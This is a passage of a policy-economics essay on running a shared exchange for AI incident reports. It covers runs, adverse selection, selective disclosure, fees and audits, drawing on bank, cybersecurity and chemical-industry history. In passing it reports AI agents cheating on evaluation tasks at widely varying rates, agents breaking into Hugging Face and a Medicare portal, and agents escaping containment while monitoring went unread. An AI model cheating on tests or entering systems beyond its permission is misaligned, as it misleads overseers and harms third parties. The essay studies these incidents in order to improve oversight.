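For example, let S be 20%, π 50%, D 100, I 10 and V 100. The leader expects to lose 20 and the follower 40, so each company would rather lead than follow. The damage doesn't affect this choice because both companies bear it equally. If the other values stay fixed, leading is better than following once V passes about 33, but the leader doesn't expect a profit until V passes 150. Kapelko calls the range between these two values of V the "Suicide Region". Safety research narrows the region by raising π, the chance of a safe launch, and in this example the region disappears when π reaches about 97%.

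Cooperation between two companies can leave less time for safety research. Sharing computing power or data makes both companies' projects more valuable, so they launch sooner. Kapelko therefore sets the fee equal to the extra damage each deal is expected to cause, a charge economists call a Pigouvian tax.

Developers would still have to want the deal. Suppose it creates a gain of 10 for two companies together, but searching, negotiating and checking on each other would cost them 12. If the matchmaker does that work for a fee of 6, each company gains 2, whereas each would lose 1 by making the deal directly.

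But a fee large enough to cover the danger may be more than any developer would pay. If a deal brought a launch forward enough to raise the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points, the fee would have to be $20 billion to cover the expected damage. Few deals would be worth that much, so a voluntary matchmaker would have to undercharge or lose its customers. Kapelko acknowledges that there is no accepted way to measure the damage, but assumes that moderate fees will leave plenty of room for profit.

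Spending the money well is just as hard, because some safety research also makes models more capable. Kapelko proves that if too much of the funded research has this effect, arranging more deals can't make the scheme work. In that case, having a well-funded matchmaker would be worse than having no matchmaker. Kapelko proposes screening each project for how closely it is linked to general capability, although no method can remove the overlap entirely.

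An intermediary for incident reports would carry less of this risk, because a warning about a flawed test environment doesn't give a rival more computing power. Such warnings might still speed up development a little if better containment let companies run larger experiments sooner. Fewer escapes seem worth that speedup, but the speedup is a reason to keep commercial research out of the exchange.

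Kapelko's matchmaker would enforce its fees by excluding any developer that used it to find a partner and then dealt with that partner directly. The developer would save its half of one fee but lose its share of every future deal. Like suspending developer A from receiving reports, exclusion is a serious threat only while enough other developers are still taking part.

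## Runs: why members may all stop sharing at once

An exchange of incident reports is worth joining only while other developers contribute, so each member has to guess what the rest will do. Bank depositors face a similar problem. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) showed that a bank with sound investments can fail simply because its depositors expect one another to withdraw.

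### How a sound bank can fail

*Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) illustrates the model with an example, scaled up here, in which 100 people each deposit $100 in a bank. The bank invests the $10,000 in projects that will pay $20,000 after two years, but only $10,000 if it ends them after one. Twenty-five depositors will need their money after a year, though nobody knows in advance which ones. The bank promises $128 to anyone who withdraws after one year and expects to pay about $181 to anyone who waits for two.

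| Depositors who withdraw after one year | What the bank pays them in total | What each of the others gets after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | $3,200 | $181 |
| 50 | $6,400 | $144 |
| 60 | $7,680 | $116 |
| 75 | $9,600 | $32 |
| 79 or more | All $10,000 | Nothing |

If only those 25 people withdraw, everyone else does better by waiting, which pays $181 instead of $128. If more than 56 people withdraw, waiting pays less than withdrawing. A depositor who expects 60 people to withdraw does better to withdraw too, since waiting would pay only $116. Waiting and withdrawing can therefore both be rational, and either can last, because no depositor gains by being the only one to act differently.

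A run usually needs a trigger that nearly everybody notices. Diamond's example is a newspaper story that a bank is doing badly, which can start a run even if many readers know the story is false.

### Ten developers and a tipping point

The same reasoning applies to information. Suppose ten developers send incident reports to an exchange that shows them only to contributors. Each developer gains 1 unit from every other contributor, and contributing costs it 5 units in staff time, lost secrets and legal risk. A developer that leaves gains nothing and pays nothing. The numbers are invented, but they give a simple rule:

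payoff from contributing = number of other contributors − 5

If all ten developers contribute, each gains 4 from sharing with the nine others, so none wants to leave. A developer that started alone would lose 5, so nobody wants to start if nobody else is contributing. A developer breaks even when five others contribute, so it will stay only if it expects at least six others to do so.

This exchange can survive three departures, because each of the seven remaining members still has six others. After a fourth, the remaining six break even. After a fifth, the remaining five each lose 1 unit by staying, so they should all leave. Reviving the exchange would then be difficult, because at least seven developers would have to return together.

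A run on an information-sharing intermediary should be slower than a run on a bank. Depositors race to withdraw because the first get their money and the last get nothing. A developer that leaves first only avoids sending a few reports, so it can wait to see whether a rumour is true. But outsiders could easily miss such a run, because a developer can remain a member and send only trivial reports.

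Members can also have good reason to leave regardless of what the others do. If a court actually opened the exchange's files, and the harm to each contributor rose to 10 units, each developer would lose 1 unit overall even with nine others contributing, so reassuring them that the others plan to stay wouldn't help.

### The New York Clearing House

Before the Federal Reserve opened in 1914, American banks had no central bank to lend to them in a panic. New York's banks relied on the Clearing House, an association they had founded in 1853 to settle cheques among themselves.

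Bank clearing houses also supervised their members. McSherry and Wilson mention audits, minimum reserves and limits on the interest banks could pay depositors. Gorton and Mullineaux (1987), in *The Joint Production of Confidence*, argue that this monitoring reduced unequal information. Depositors couldn't easily tell a sound bank from a weak one, but rival bankers who could inspect a bank's books had a much better chance.

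In a panic, the Clearing House issued *loan certificates*. A bank short of cash pledged bonds or other assets to a committee of bankers, which typically lent it certificates worth up to 75% of the assets' value. Other members accepted the certificates instead of cash when they settled cheques, which left more cash for depositors. For example, a bank might pledge $1 million of bonds, receive $750,000 in certificates and then fail. If the bonds sold for $600,000, the other members would share the $150,000 loss. Gorton (1985), in *Clearinghouses and the Origin of Central Banking in the United States*, compares the banks in a panic to a single firm that provided deposit insurance.

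The Clearing House issued certificates in five panics between 1873 and 1907.

| Panic | Certificates issued in New York | Did the banks also restrict cash withdrawals? |
|---|---|---|
| 1873 | $27 million | Yes |
| 1884 | $25 million | No |
| 1890 | $17 million | No |
| 1893 | $41 million | Yes |
| 1907 | $101 million | Yes |

Joint backing was evidently useful, but in the three worst panics it didn't restore confidence by itself.

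The Clearing House normally published each member's figures every week. During the panic of 1907, it published only the members' combined totals, so depositors could no longer pick out the weakest bank and start a run there.

That panic began in October, after speculators failed to corner the shares of a copper company. Depositors withdrew money from banks connected with the speculators, including the Mercantile National Bank, which belonged to the Clearing House. The Clearing House examined Mercantile's books, declared it solvent and supported it on condition that its president, Augustus Heinze, and its directors resign.

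The Knickerbocker Trust Company, whose president had links to the same speculators, was not a member. It depended on a member bank to settle its cheques, and on 21 October that bank announced it would stop. The next day depositors withdrew about $8 million in a few hours, and the Knickerbocker closed. It reopened the following March, so it may have been short of cash rather than insolvent.

In a 2000 study, Jon Moen and Ellis Tallman tested how much access to a clearing house mattered by comparing New York's trust companies with Chicago's, which had closer ties to their local clearing house. Deposits fell much more in New York. Access probably helped, but the panic started in New York, so its trust companies would have suffered more in any case.

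An AI intermediary could use inspections in a similar way. If developers heard that one member had leaked the others' reports, the intermediary could inspect that member and announce what it found before anyone left. It could not do this for a developer that had never agreed to inspections.

### A run or one large exit?

The decline of Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) looks at first like a run. The US government opened AIS in 2016 as a free system for exchanging *threat indicators*, such as internet addresses that attackers use. In 2024 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that the number of indicators shared had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*. Membership had fallen from 304 to 135.

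The DHS inspector general's next report, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), gives the figures for each year.

| Year | Members | Indicators shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The 93% figure is correct, but most of the drop in membership came a year before most of the drop in indicators. In 2021 membership halved, while the number of indicators fell by only 18%. In 2022 membership fell by 10% and the number of indicators by 92%.

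Nearly all of the 2022 drop in volume came from one large contributor's exit, so it was not a run. According to SANS, a cybersecurity training company, a change in the law had led one federal agency to hand its role in the programme to another. The outgoing agency had shared about 9 million indicators in 2021, and its successor shared 16,697 in 2022. The Record reports that the agency that stopped sharing had unspecified security concerns about transferring information to AIS.

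The loss of members in 2021 looks more like a run, but there is no direct evidence that members left because they expected others to leave. The inspector general partly blamed the lack of a strategy for recruiting and keeping members, which may have contributed. But the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which runs AIS, didn't pause its outreach until May 2022, after the biggest fall in membership.

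The recovery in 2024 depended just as heavily on one member. A cybersecurity platform that joined in March supplied more than 80% of the indicators in each of the two main collections, one for federal agencies and one for all members, so the volume would collapse again if it left.

The volume of shared indicators is also a poor measure of usefulness. SANS criticises the inspector general for focusing on volume rather than on whether the indicators helped to prevent attacks. DHS OIG (2022) itself found limited progress on quality while volume rose. In the latest review, members who gave feedback called the system useful, but only 10 of the 135 approached replied.

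The exit of one large contributor can cause a collapse even if nobody panics. Suppose one of the ten developers in the earlier example provides 5 units of information to each of the others, and the other nine provide half a unit each. An ordinary member receives 9 units, as before, and gains 4 after its cost of 5. If the large contributor leaves, an ordinary member receives only 4 units, less than its cost, so it should leave too. The large contributor has good reason to leave, because it receives only 4.5 units from the other nine.

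AIS lost another 47 members in 2023, after its largest contributor stopped sharing. The remaining 88 may have stayed because receiving indicators required little of them. An AI exchange that required every member to contribute would be more vulnerable to such departures, and it should track how much of its useful information comes from its largest contributor.

### The 2015 Act and its lapses

Companies that share threat indicators rely on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It lets them exchange indicators and defensive measures with each other and the government, provided they remove personal information unrelated to the threat. The Act protects them from lawsuits over sharing that follows its rules. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) also lists an antitrust exemption, confidential treatment for business information given to the government,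 and precedence over state law. Sharing an indicator doesn't waive legal privilege, so a company can warn others while keeping its lawyers' advice confidential.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act would cover only part of an AI incident report. Its definition of a threat indicator includes methods of defeating security controls and exploiting flaws, according to the Intelligence Community OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025). OpenAI could probably have relied on the Act to share how its agents got into Hugging Face. An explanation of why OpenAI's monitoring took a week to notice the intrusion is much less likely to qualify.

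Congress set the Act to expire after ten years and has since renewed it only for short periods. It lapsed on 1 October 2025, during a government shutdown, and Congress restored it about six weeks later. It lapsed again at the end of January 2026, and President Trump signed a retroactive renewal on 3 February. In September Congress extended it to 11 December.

A longer renewal has proved difficult. The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026), but the Senate's version stalled in July. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the Act, has blocked a long renewal because he wants it to address free speech concerns, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). The defence bill was still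 unfinished in early December. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) describes White House preparations for temporary government funding until 31 March, and the funding measure might include another short extension of the Act.

These lapses offer a rough test of whether losing legal protection starts a run. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) reported that the 2025 lapse seemed to have had little effect on sharing. Companies may have kept sharing because they expected Congress to restore the protection. They would probably react differently if they thought the loss was permanent. In July, industry associations warned House leaders that Gold Eagle, the government's clearinghouse for software flaws, would be "fundamentally at risk" without the Act.

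If the Act expires, its protections continue for anything companies shared before the expiry date. A lapse therefore gives companies a reason to stop sending new indicators, but not to worry about earlier ones. An AI law could copy this rule, which would be especially useful for an exchange that keeps its reports.

### How an exchange could prevent a run

Banks traditionally stopped runs by suspending withdrawals. If the bank in Diamond's example lets only 25 people withdraw after one year, the others know that their $181 is safe and have no reason to rush. A notice period could similarly help prevent a run on an exchange. If a developer had to keep reporting for six months after announcing its departure, other members would still receive its reports, and the intermediary would have time to check any rumour behind the decision.

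Suspending withdrawals hurts depositors who urgently need their money. A notice period would similarly force a developer to keep sharing even if it had a good reason to stop, such as proof that the exchange had leaked its reports. Announcing a departure could also alarm other members, as a queue outside a bank alarms depositors. And it is easier to make a departing developer send reports than to ensure that those reports are useful.

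Another remedy is to reduce what a developer loses by contributing. Suppose 3 of the 5 units of loss come from the risk of leaks and lawsuits. If an indemnity for leaks and a law like the 2015 Act removed that risk, a developer would need only three others, instead of six, to gain from staying. But a lone contributor would lose 2, so a run could still empty the exchange.

Members might also lose private insurance when they needed it most. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) warn in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that insurers could suddenly withdraw cover after an AI catastrophe, noting that terrorism insurance collapsed after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

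A retained archive can remove the bad outcome. Suppose the exchange keeps all past reports and lets only current contributors search them, and this access is worth 6 units to each of them. The payoff from contributing is then the number of other contributors − 5 + 6, or that number plus 1.

| Other contributors | Payoff with no remedy | Payoff if the cost falls to 2 | Payoff with an archive worth 6 |
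|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| 6 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 5 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | −3 | 0 | 3 |
| 0 | −5 | −2 | 1 |

With the archive, even a developer that expects everyone else to leave gains 1 by contributing. Each of the ten should therefore stay no matter what it expects the others to do, so a run can't start.

This works only if leaving means losing access. If members could still search the archive after leaving, or had already copied it, it would give them no reason to stay. Members must also be unable to withdraw their old reports, or the archive would shrink during a run as a bank's assets do.

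The archive's value would be hard to maintain because AI systems change quickly. If nobody added reports and it lost a tenth of its value each year, after two years it would be worth less than the 5 units it costs to contribute, and a lone contributor would again do better to leave. A large archive would also attract hackers and plaintiffs' lawyers. If keeping it raised the cost of contributing from 5 units to 7, a lone contributor would lose 1 unit even with the archive. A smaller archive would still help. One worth 4 units would reduce the number of other contributors a developer needs for contributing to be worthwhile from six to two.

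The intermediary could also imitate deposit insurance by promising to cover the losses of developers that contribute when too few others do. A lone contributor would lose 5 units. With three contributors, each would have only two others sharing and would lose 3 units, for a total of 9, the most the intermediary could have to cover. If it held slightly more than that and promised to pay contributors a little more than they lost, developers would always do better by staying than by leaving. All ten would then contribute, so the intermediary would never have to pay.

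Diamond and Dybvig found that a credible promise of deposit insurance can work this way. They thought governments were better placed to make such a promise because governments can raise taxes, while a private insurer has to hold reserves. An AI exchange would also need someone to check the reports, since a developer could otherwise send worthless ones and claim the payment.

### The cost of hiding weak members

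An AI exchange could publish only pooled figures, as the Clearing House did in 1907. Customers and lawyers would then find it harder to single out the developer with the most incidents, so members would have less reason to leave after a bad year.

But pooling also hides useful differences between developers. If one developer reports ten escaped agents in a year and five others report one each, the pooled total is 15, or an average of 2.5 per developer. Customers can't tell which company to avoid, the five careful developers look worse than they are, and the careless one is under less pressure to improve.

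The New York bankers had better grounds for secrecy than an AI exchange would have at first. The Clearing House could inspect its members and make them replace their managers, and the other members could lose money if it supported a bad bank. An exchange that only passed on reports would have none of these checks, and its secrecy would protect careless developers.

Any secrecy should also have limits. Victims need to know at once whose agents have entered their systems, and regulators may need the developer's name to stop further harm. The exchange could publish each developer's figures after a fixed delay, perhaps a year. That would give a frightened member less reason to leave immediately, though its lawyers would still worry about eventual publication. Permanent secrecy would reassure members more, but it would especially appeal to developers with a lot to hide.

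## Adverse selection: which developers join and what they share

Membership terms other than secrecy, such as a promise of compensation or a respectable badge, can also appeal most to the wrong developers. George Akerlof described the general problem in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), a paper about used cars.

Owners know how good their cars are, but buyers can't tell. Suppose the cars are worth anything from nothing to $20,000 to their owners, with every value equally common, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. Every car ought to be sold. But at a price of $10,000, only people whose cars are worth less than that will sell. Those cars are worth $5,000 on average to their owners and $7,500 to buyers, so a buyer should expect to lose $2,500. If the price falls, the owners of the best remaining cars won't sell either. Whatever buyers pay, they can expect a car worth three-quarters of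 the price, so nobody trades.

### How a flat fee drives out careful developers

An intermediary that covers the cost of incidents is in a similar position to the buyers, because each developer knows more about its own risk than the intermediary does. Suppose covering five developers would cost $1 million, $2 million, $3 million, $4 million and $5 million a year. Each developer would pay up to $0.6 million more than its own cost to be rid of the risk. The intermediary can't tell which developers are riskier, so it charges every member the average cost and raises the fee when that average rises.

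| Developer's yearly cost | Most it would pay | At a fee of $3 million | At $4 million | At $4.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $1.6 million | Leaves | | |
| $2 million | $2.6 million | Leaves | | |
| $3 million | $3.6 million | Stays | Leaves | |
| $4 million | $4.6 million | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| $5 million | $5.6 million | Stays | Stays | Stays |

The three safest developers end up outside, although each would have gained from joining at a fee that matched its own cost.

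Vetting reduces adverse selection but doesn't eliminate it. If the intermediary turns away the two riskiest developers, the other three cost $2 million on average. The safest will pay only $1.6 million, so it leaves. The fee then rises to $2.5 million, and the remaining two stay. Excluding the $3 million developer as well would lower the fee to $1.5 million and keep the safest, but the two members would have very little information to share.

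Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1976 that an insurer can sometimes get customers to reveal their risk by offering a choice of policies. Suppose a careful developer has a 10% chance each year of causing $100 million of damage, and a careless one has a 30% chance. The intermediary offers full cover for $30 million, or cover for a tenth of the damage for $1 million. The small policy is cheap for the careless developer, since it pays out $3 million a year on average, but it leaves $90 million of possible damage uncovered. If that worries the developer enough, it will buy full cover and reveal that it is careless. The careful developer buys the small policy, because full cover costs three times its average loss.

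To protect itself, the intermediary offers the careful developer a fair rate but only a tenth of the cover it wants. If the intermediary offered much more cover at that rate, the careless developer would switch to the same contract.

Insurance markets don't always show adverse selection. Pierre-André Chiappori and Bernard Salanié found in 2000 that new French drivers who bought fuller car insurance had no more accidents than those who bought the minimum. New drivers may not know how risky they are, and cautious people may buy more cover. Both explanations could apply to AI developers. OpenAI was slow to notice the Medicare breach, and a developer that doesn't know its own risk can't use it to decide whether a fee is worth paying. The most careful developers may also be the most eager to hear about other companies' failures.

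Risky members are not clearly a disadvantage for a body that only passes on information, because they have the most incidents to report and the most to learn. A guarantor loses money on them, but an information clearinghouse is worse off only if they join and then don't report their incidents.

### Sharing the harmless part

A careful choice of members therefore doesn't guarantee useful reports. In a year, a developer might discover seven jailbreaks that work on many models, two attacks by outsiders, and that nobody had been reading its monitoring alerts at weekends. If it sends only the first nine findings to the exchange, it has shared 90% of what it found, and any count of reports will make it look like an exemplary member even though it withheld its own failure.

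The Frontier Model Forum's work against companies that copy models involves sharing information that is harmless to the developer that shares it. If an intermediary's members send only this kind of information, the others might be worse off than with no reports at all. If five developers each send nine items and none mentions a monitoring failure, all five may conclude that monitoring is working well across the industry.

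### When silence gives a developer away

In theory, customers and regulators can prevent this selection by assuming the worst. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each made this argument in 1981. Suppose five developers had 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 serious incidents last year. They don't have to publish their figures, but any figure they publish must be true. A customer who hears nothing assumes the average, which is 2.

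The developers with 0 and 1 incidents publish their counts, because they look better than the average of 2. The silent developers now average 3, so the developer with 2 publishes. That raises the average of the remaining two to 3.5, so the developer with 3 publishes. Only the developer with 4 is still silent, and the customer can infer its count. The customer therefore knows every developer's count, even though publishing was voluntary.

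The argument assumes that publishing doesn't hurt a developer. California's use of OpenAI's disclosures in its lawsuit makes that hard to believe. A developer with middling results may reasonably decide that looking slightly better isn't worth the risk of a lawsuit. The argument also assumes that customers know each developer has a figure to publish. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that when outsiders are unsure whether a firm has information, the firm can withhold bad news because its silence might mean it has nothing to report.

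Suppose an outside tester can score a developer's containment from 0 to 100, and all scores are equally common. Of 100 developers, 75 have been tested and 25 haven't, but customers don't know which. Developers that scored above about 33 publish their scores. That leaves 50 silent: the 25 untested ones, which would average 50, and 25 that scored below about 33 and average about 17. Customers therefore assume that a silent developer would score about 33, the average of the whole silent group. A developer that scored 20 is better off saying nothing and letting customers think it might never have been tested.

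If only 4 of the 100 were untested, developers would publish anything above about 17, and only 16 would hide their scores. An intermediary could go further by publishing the name of every developer that has taken the test, without the results. Silence from a developer on that list would look as bad as in Grossman and Milgrom's argument.

Incident reports are much closer to Dye's case. A developer that had no escapes, one that missed an escape, and one that is hiding an escape all report nothing. Good monitoring can even be a disadvantage, because a developer known to watch its agents closely will find it harder to pretend that it saw nothing. Outsiders cannot infer much from a low count unless they know how well each developer looks for incidents.

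### The chemical industry's experiment

The chemical industry provides better evidence than AI on who joins a voluntary safety programme. In 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, and Americans came to distrust the whole industry. The main American chemical trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt. It had ten principles and six codes, with over 100 management practices on matters such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning.

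Members set their own targets and graded their own progress. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it expelled none in the programme's first decade. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared members with the rest of the industry, using emissions reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and calculated whether each facility polluted more or less than others of its size in the same line of business. Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members in 1990, as were companies in dirtier lines of business. Large and well-known companies also joined more often, probably because they had more to lose from the industry's bad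 name.

This evidence that the programme attracted polluters is weaker than it first appears, because the founding members already belonged to the trade association and many had presumably joined it for its lobbying. Companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 are a fairer test, because they knew that membership came with Responsible Care. They too polluted more than expected, although the link between membership and pollution was weaker. There was no spiral like the one in the fee example. Companies that left resembled those that stayed, and the mix of members hardly changed.

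King and Lenox also found no sign that membership made companies clean up faster. In their simpler comparison, members improved more slowly than non-members, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for lasting differences between companies. The industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise its progress even if the programme had contributed nothing to it.

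Companies that choose to join may differ from the others in ways that emissions data don't reveal. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, dealt with this by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were measuring. For example, if local pressure makes Dow clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper for the whole company. Its Louisiana plant then enters the programme for reasons unrelated to pollution in Louisiana.

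A study of 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001 found that membership did not reduce pollution relative to a plant's size. In some estimates, membership raised toxic air pollution by 7% to 9%, more than a typical plant's yearly improvement of 6%. The results also suggest that companies joined when they found pollution hard to cut, possibly because they wanted to learn from the others. Wanting to learn is a more sympathetic motive than hiding, but both lead the same companies to join.

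The record on accidents is much better. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a cut of 69%. A different method, which matched members' plants with similar non-member plants, gave an estimate of 0.66 accidents a year per 100 plants. The estimates differ widely, but both indicate that membership reduced accidents.

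One plausible reason for the difference is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant, while most of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours, so the company has more reason to use advice about explosions. AI developers may similarly make good use of shared lessons about failures that damage their own systems, but much less use of lessons about agents that break into other people's systems.

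Members also gained some protection from other companies' accidents without having to earn it. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that one company's accident did less harm to other chemical companies after the industry set up the programme. A dirty company benefits as much as a clean one, and probably needs the protection more.

### Which trades reach a clearing house

Clearing houses have to worry about which trades members bring as well as which members they admit. The economist Craig Pirrong has argued that big dealers often understand complex derivatives better than the clearing house does, so they bring it more of the trades for which it requires too little margin and fewer of those for which it requires too much. Nasdaq's overly generous discount for Einar Aas would fit this pattern, although there is no evidence that he chose his contracts to get it.

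Mario Bellia, Loriana Pelizzon and colleagues studied European trades in credit default swaps on government debt, which are contracts that pay out if a government fails to repay. Traders could choose whether to use a clearing house, and they were more likely to use one when the other party was risky. That is a sensible use of a clearing house, but it means the clearing house tends to receive the riskier trades. This is adverse selection only to the extent that the clearing house can't see the risk and charge for it. Traders' choices also depended on how much margin they could save by adding a trade to those already cleared.

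If an AI intermediary paid compensation, developers might similarly handle small incidents privately and report only those likely to lead to a large claim.

### How far apart AI developers are

Adverse selection matters mainly when some developers are riskier than others, and they appear to be. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes tests of how often AI agents cheat on tasks. These are its figures for five models across 25 scenarios.

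| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The average cheating rate is about 25%. If an intermediary used cheating as its measure of risk and charged the same fee for every model, the fee for GPT-6.2 Astra would be about 32 times what its own rate justified. Cheating on a test is not the same as causing damage, so setting fees this way would require better evidence. But with rates this far apart, a flat fee would be very hard to defend to the companies at the top of the table.

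Google appears twice, with rates that differ almost eightfold. Charging each developer a single fee would therefore ignore much of the variation, and Google could choose which of its models to include. Size or capability would be a poor substitute for testing. According to CyberScoop, Britain's AI Security Institute found that a model's tendency to cheat was unrelated to its capability, and its researchers suspected that training techniques were responsible.

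Public tests like these reduce adverse selection, because an intermediary can read them too. But they cover released models under conditions the tester sets. OpenAI has the best figure in the table, yet its agents broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal earlier in the year. Its newer model may behave better, or the danger may have come mainly from how OpenAI ran its agents, with safeguards off and in a test environment that leaked. No test of a finished product would reveal a problem with how the agents were run.

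The Frontier Model Forum shows that riskier developers can stay out of an arrangement rather than join it. SpaceXAI, whose model cheated in about half of its runs, has not signed the Forum's agreement, while OpenAI and Anthropic have. The Forum doesn't cover members' losses, so it offers little to a developer that wants protection. An arrangement that paid for members' incidents might attract very different applicants. Google's membership is a reason not to infer too much from SpaceXAI's absence.

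Insurers already face adverse selection with AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) explains that insurers can't see which models a customer runs, how it governs them or whether the controls it describes exist. They therefore can't charge careless customers more. More than 60 American property and casualty insurers filed in 2026 to exclude AI from their policies, and state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April.

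This resembles Akerlof's vanishing market, but adverse selection is only part of the reason. Insurers also have too little history to estimate how often losses will occur, and one faulty model could produce thousands of claims at once. A few specialists do sell AI cover, with limits of about $25 million to $50 million per customer. Munich Re and Beazley both assess some of the risk before they set a price. Munich Re did its own evaluation of an AI mortgage-screening tool that it insures, and Beazley asks customers how they govern AI before it will cover them.

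### Making everyone join

Compulsory membership is the surest way to stop the safest developers leaving. In the earlier example, each of the five developers would pay $3 million. Together they would gain $3 million a year compared with having no arrangement, but the riskiest would be $2.6 million better off, while the safest would pay $1.4 million more than membership was worth to it. Careful developers would subsidise careless ones, which is unfair and weakens every developer's reason to take care.

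A law could not force a developer to stay in business on those terms. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies an AI model to competing businesses. In the model, minimum safety standards increased spending on safety, but strict ones cut profits and could make the supplier withdraw. The model covers everyday errors such as bad advice from a chatbot, not catastrophes. A fee of a few million dollars wouldn't drive out the largest developers, but it might deter a small newcomer.

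Mandatory membership also doesn't prevent selective reporting, because a developer can join as the law requires and still send only harmless items. After 2008, regulators in Europe and America required traders to clear whole classes of standard derivatives, so members could no longer choose which of those trades to clear. The AI equivalent would be a duty to report every incident of a defined kind. That duty could be harder to enforce, because regulators can find an uncleared trade in a database, while the only record of an unreported incident may be in the developer's own logs.

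### Charging by risk

If the intermediary could charge each of the five developers its exact cost, all of them would join voluntarily. It doesn't need to be that precise. Three price bands are enough in this example:

- $1 million for the safest developer
- $2.5 million for each of the next two
- $4.5 million for each of the riskiest two

Each developer's fee is below the most it would pay. With only two bands, one for the two safest developers and one for the other three, the $3 million developer would face a fee of $4 million and leave.

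The Cato Institute's *Repairing Insurance Markets* describes how competition pushes car and home insurers to sort customers into ever narrower risk classes, because an insurer that prices badly attracts other companies' riskiest customers. But car insurers have records of millions of crashes, while an AI intermediary would have a few developers and a few dozen known incidents, so its risk bands would be rough guesses at first.

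If an intermediary raises a developer's fee whenever the developer reports an incident, the developer has another reason to keep quiet, just as drivers pay for small dents themselves to avoid a higher premium. The intermediary would do better to base fees on inspections, as the nuclear operators' insurer has done with plant ratings, and to charge extra only for incidents that someone else discovers. Reporting an incident promptly would then not raise a developer's fee.

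### Auditing members

Audits could make both the bands and the reports more accurate. The chemical association behind Responsible Care eventually accepted that self-grading wasn't enough. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that the association responded to the research by announcing a new management system and compulsory outside verification of its security programme. From 2005 the association required members to get outside certification.

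*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) followed 1,136 facilities from 1996 to 2010 and compared changes in the accident records of members and other companies. It found no statistically significant effect. Serious accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest effect, and members may already have made the easy improvements.

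Certification under ISO 14001, a voluntary international standard for environmental management, has done better. Outside auditors check that companies follow the standard. Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, analysed about 3,700 American facilities and found that getting certified improved their compliance with government regulations. The government was already inspecting these facilities and could punish violations, which gave auditors' findings more weight. AI audits have no such support yet, and a developer that picks its own auditor may pick a lenient one.

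Audits are more promising as a way to address developers' failure to report incidents. Once an auditor confirms that a developer has searched its logs, the developer loses the excuse that it might not have known about an incident. The auditor doesn't have to find the incident itself.

### Expelling bad members

Michael Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared Responsible Care with three other American trade-association programmes in 2003. They found that a programme tended to attract heavier polluters unless its association was prepared to expel members that broke the rules. The American Forest & Paper Association, one of the four, had expelled members. This fits the theory, because a heavy polluter has less to gain from a membership it expects to lose. But four programmes are a small sample, and forestry differs from chemicals in many other ways.

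Expulsion is a serious threat only if membership is valuable, and that is also when it is most likely to break antitrust law. In 1985 the US Supreme Court held that a buying cooperative's expulsion of a member was not automatically illegal. The Court could have ruled differently if the cooperative had controlled something its members needed to compete. If cloud companies or large customers would deal only with members of an AI exchange, a vote by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to expel a smaller rival would invite a lawsuit. Having an independent panel decide expulsions would be safer than letting competitors vote on them.

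Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* notes that effective programmes also often rely on campaign groups or the threat of government regulation to discipline members. King and Lenox note that the nuclear industry's institute twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the federal regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. An AI exchange could likewise threaten to report members to a regulator without expelling them, provided the regulator had the power to act.

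The member with the worst record is the one whose incidents the others most need to hear about, but expelling it from the exchange would end its duty to report them. A better punishment would be to suspend its access to other members' reports while still requiring it to report its own incidents, though this would need a contract that the developer couldn't leave at will.

### Rewarding those who join

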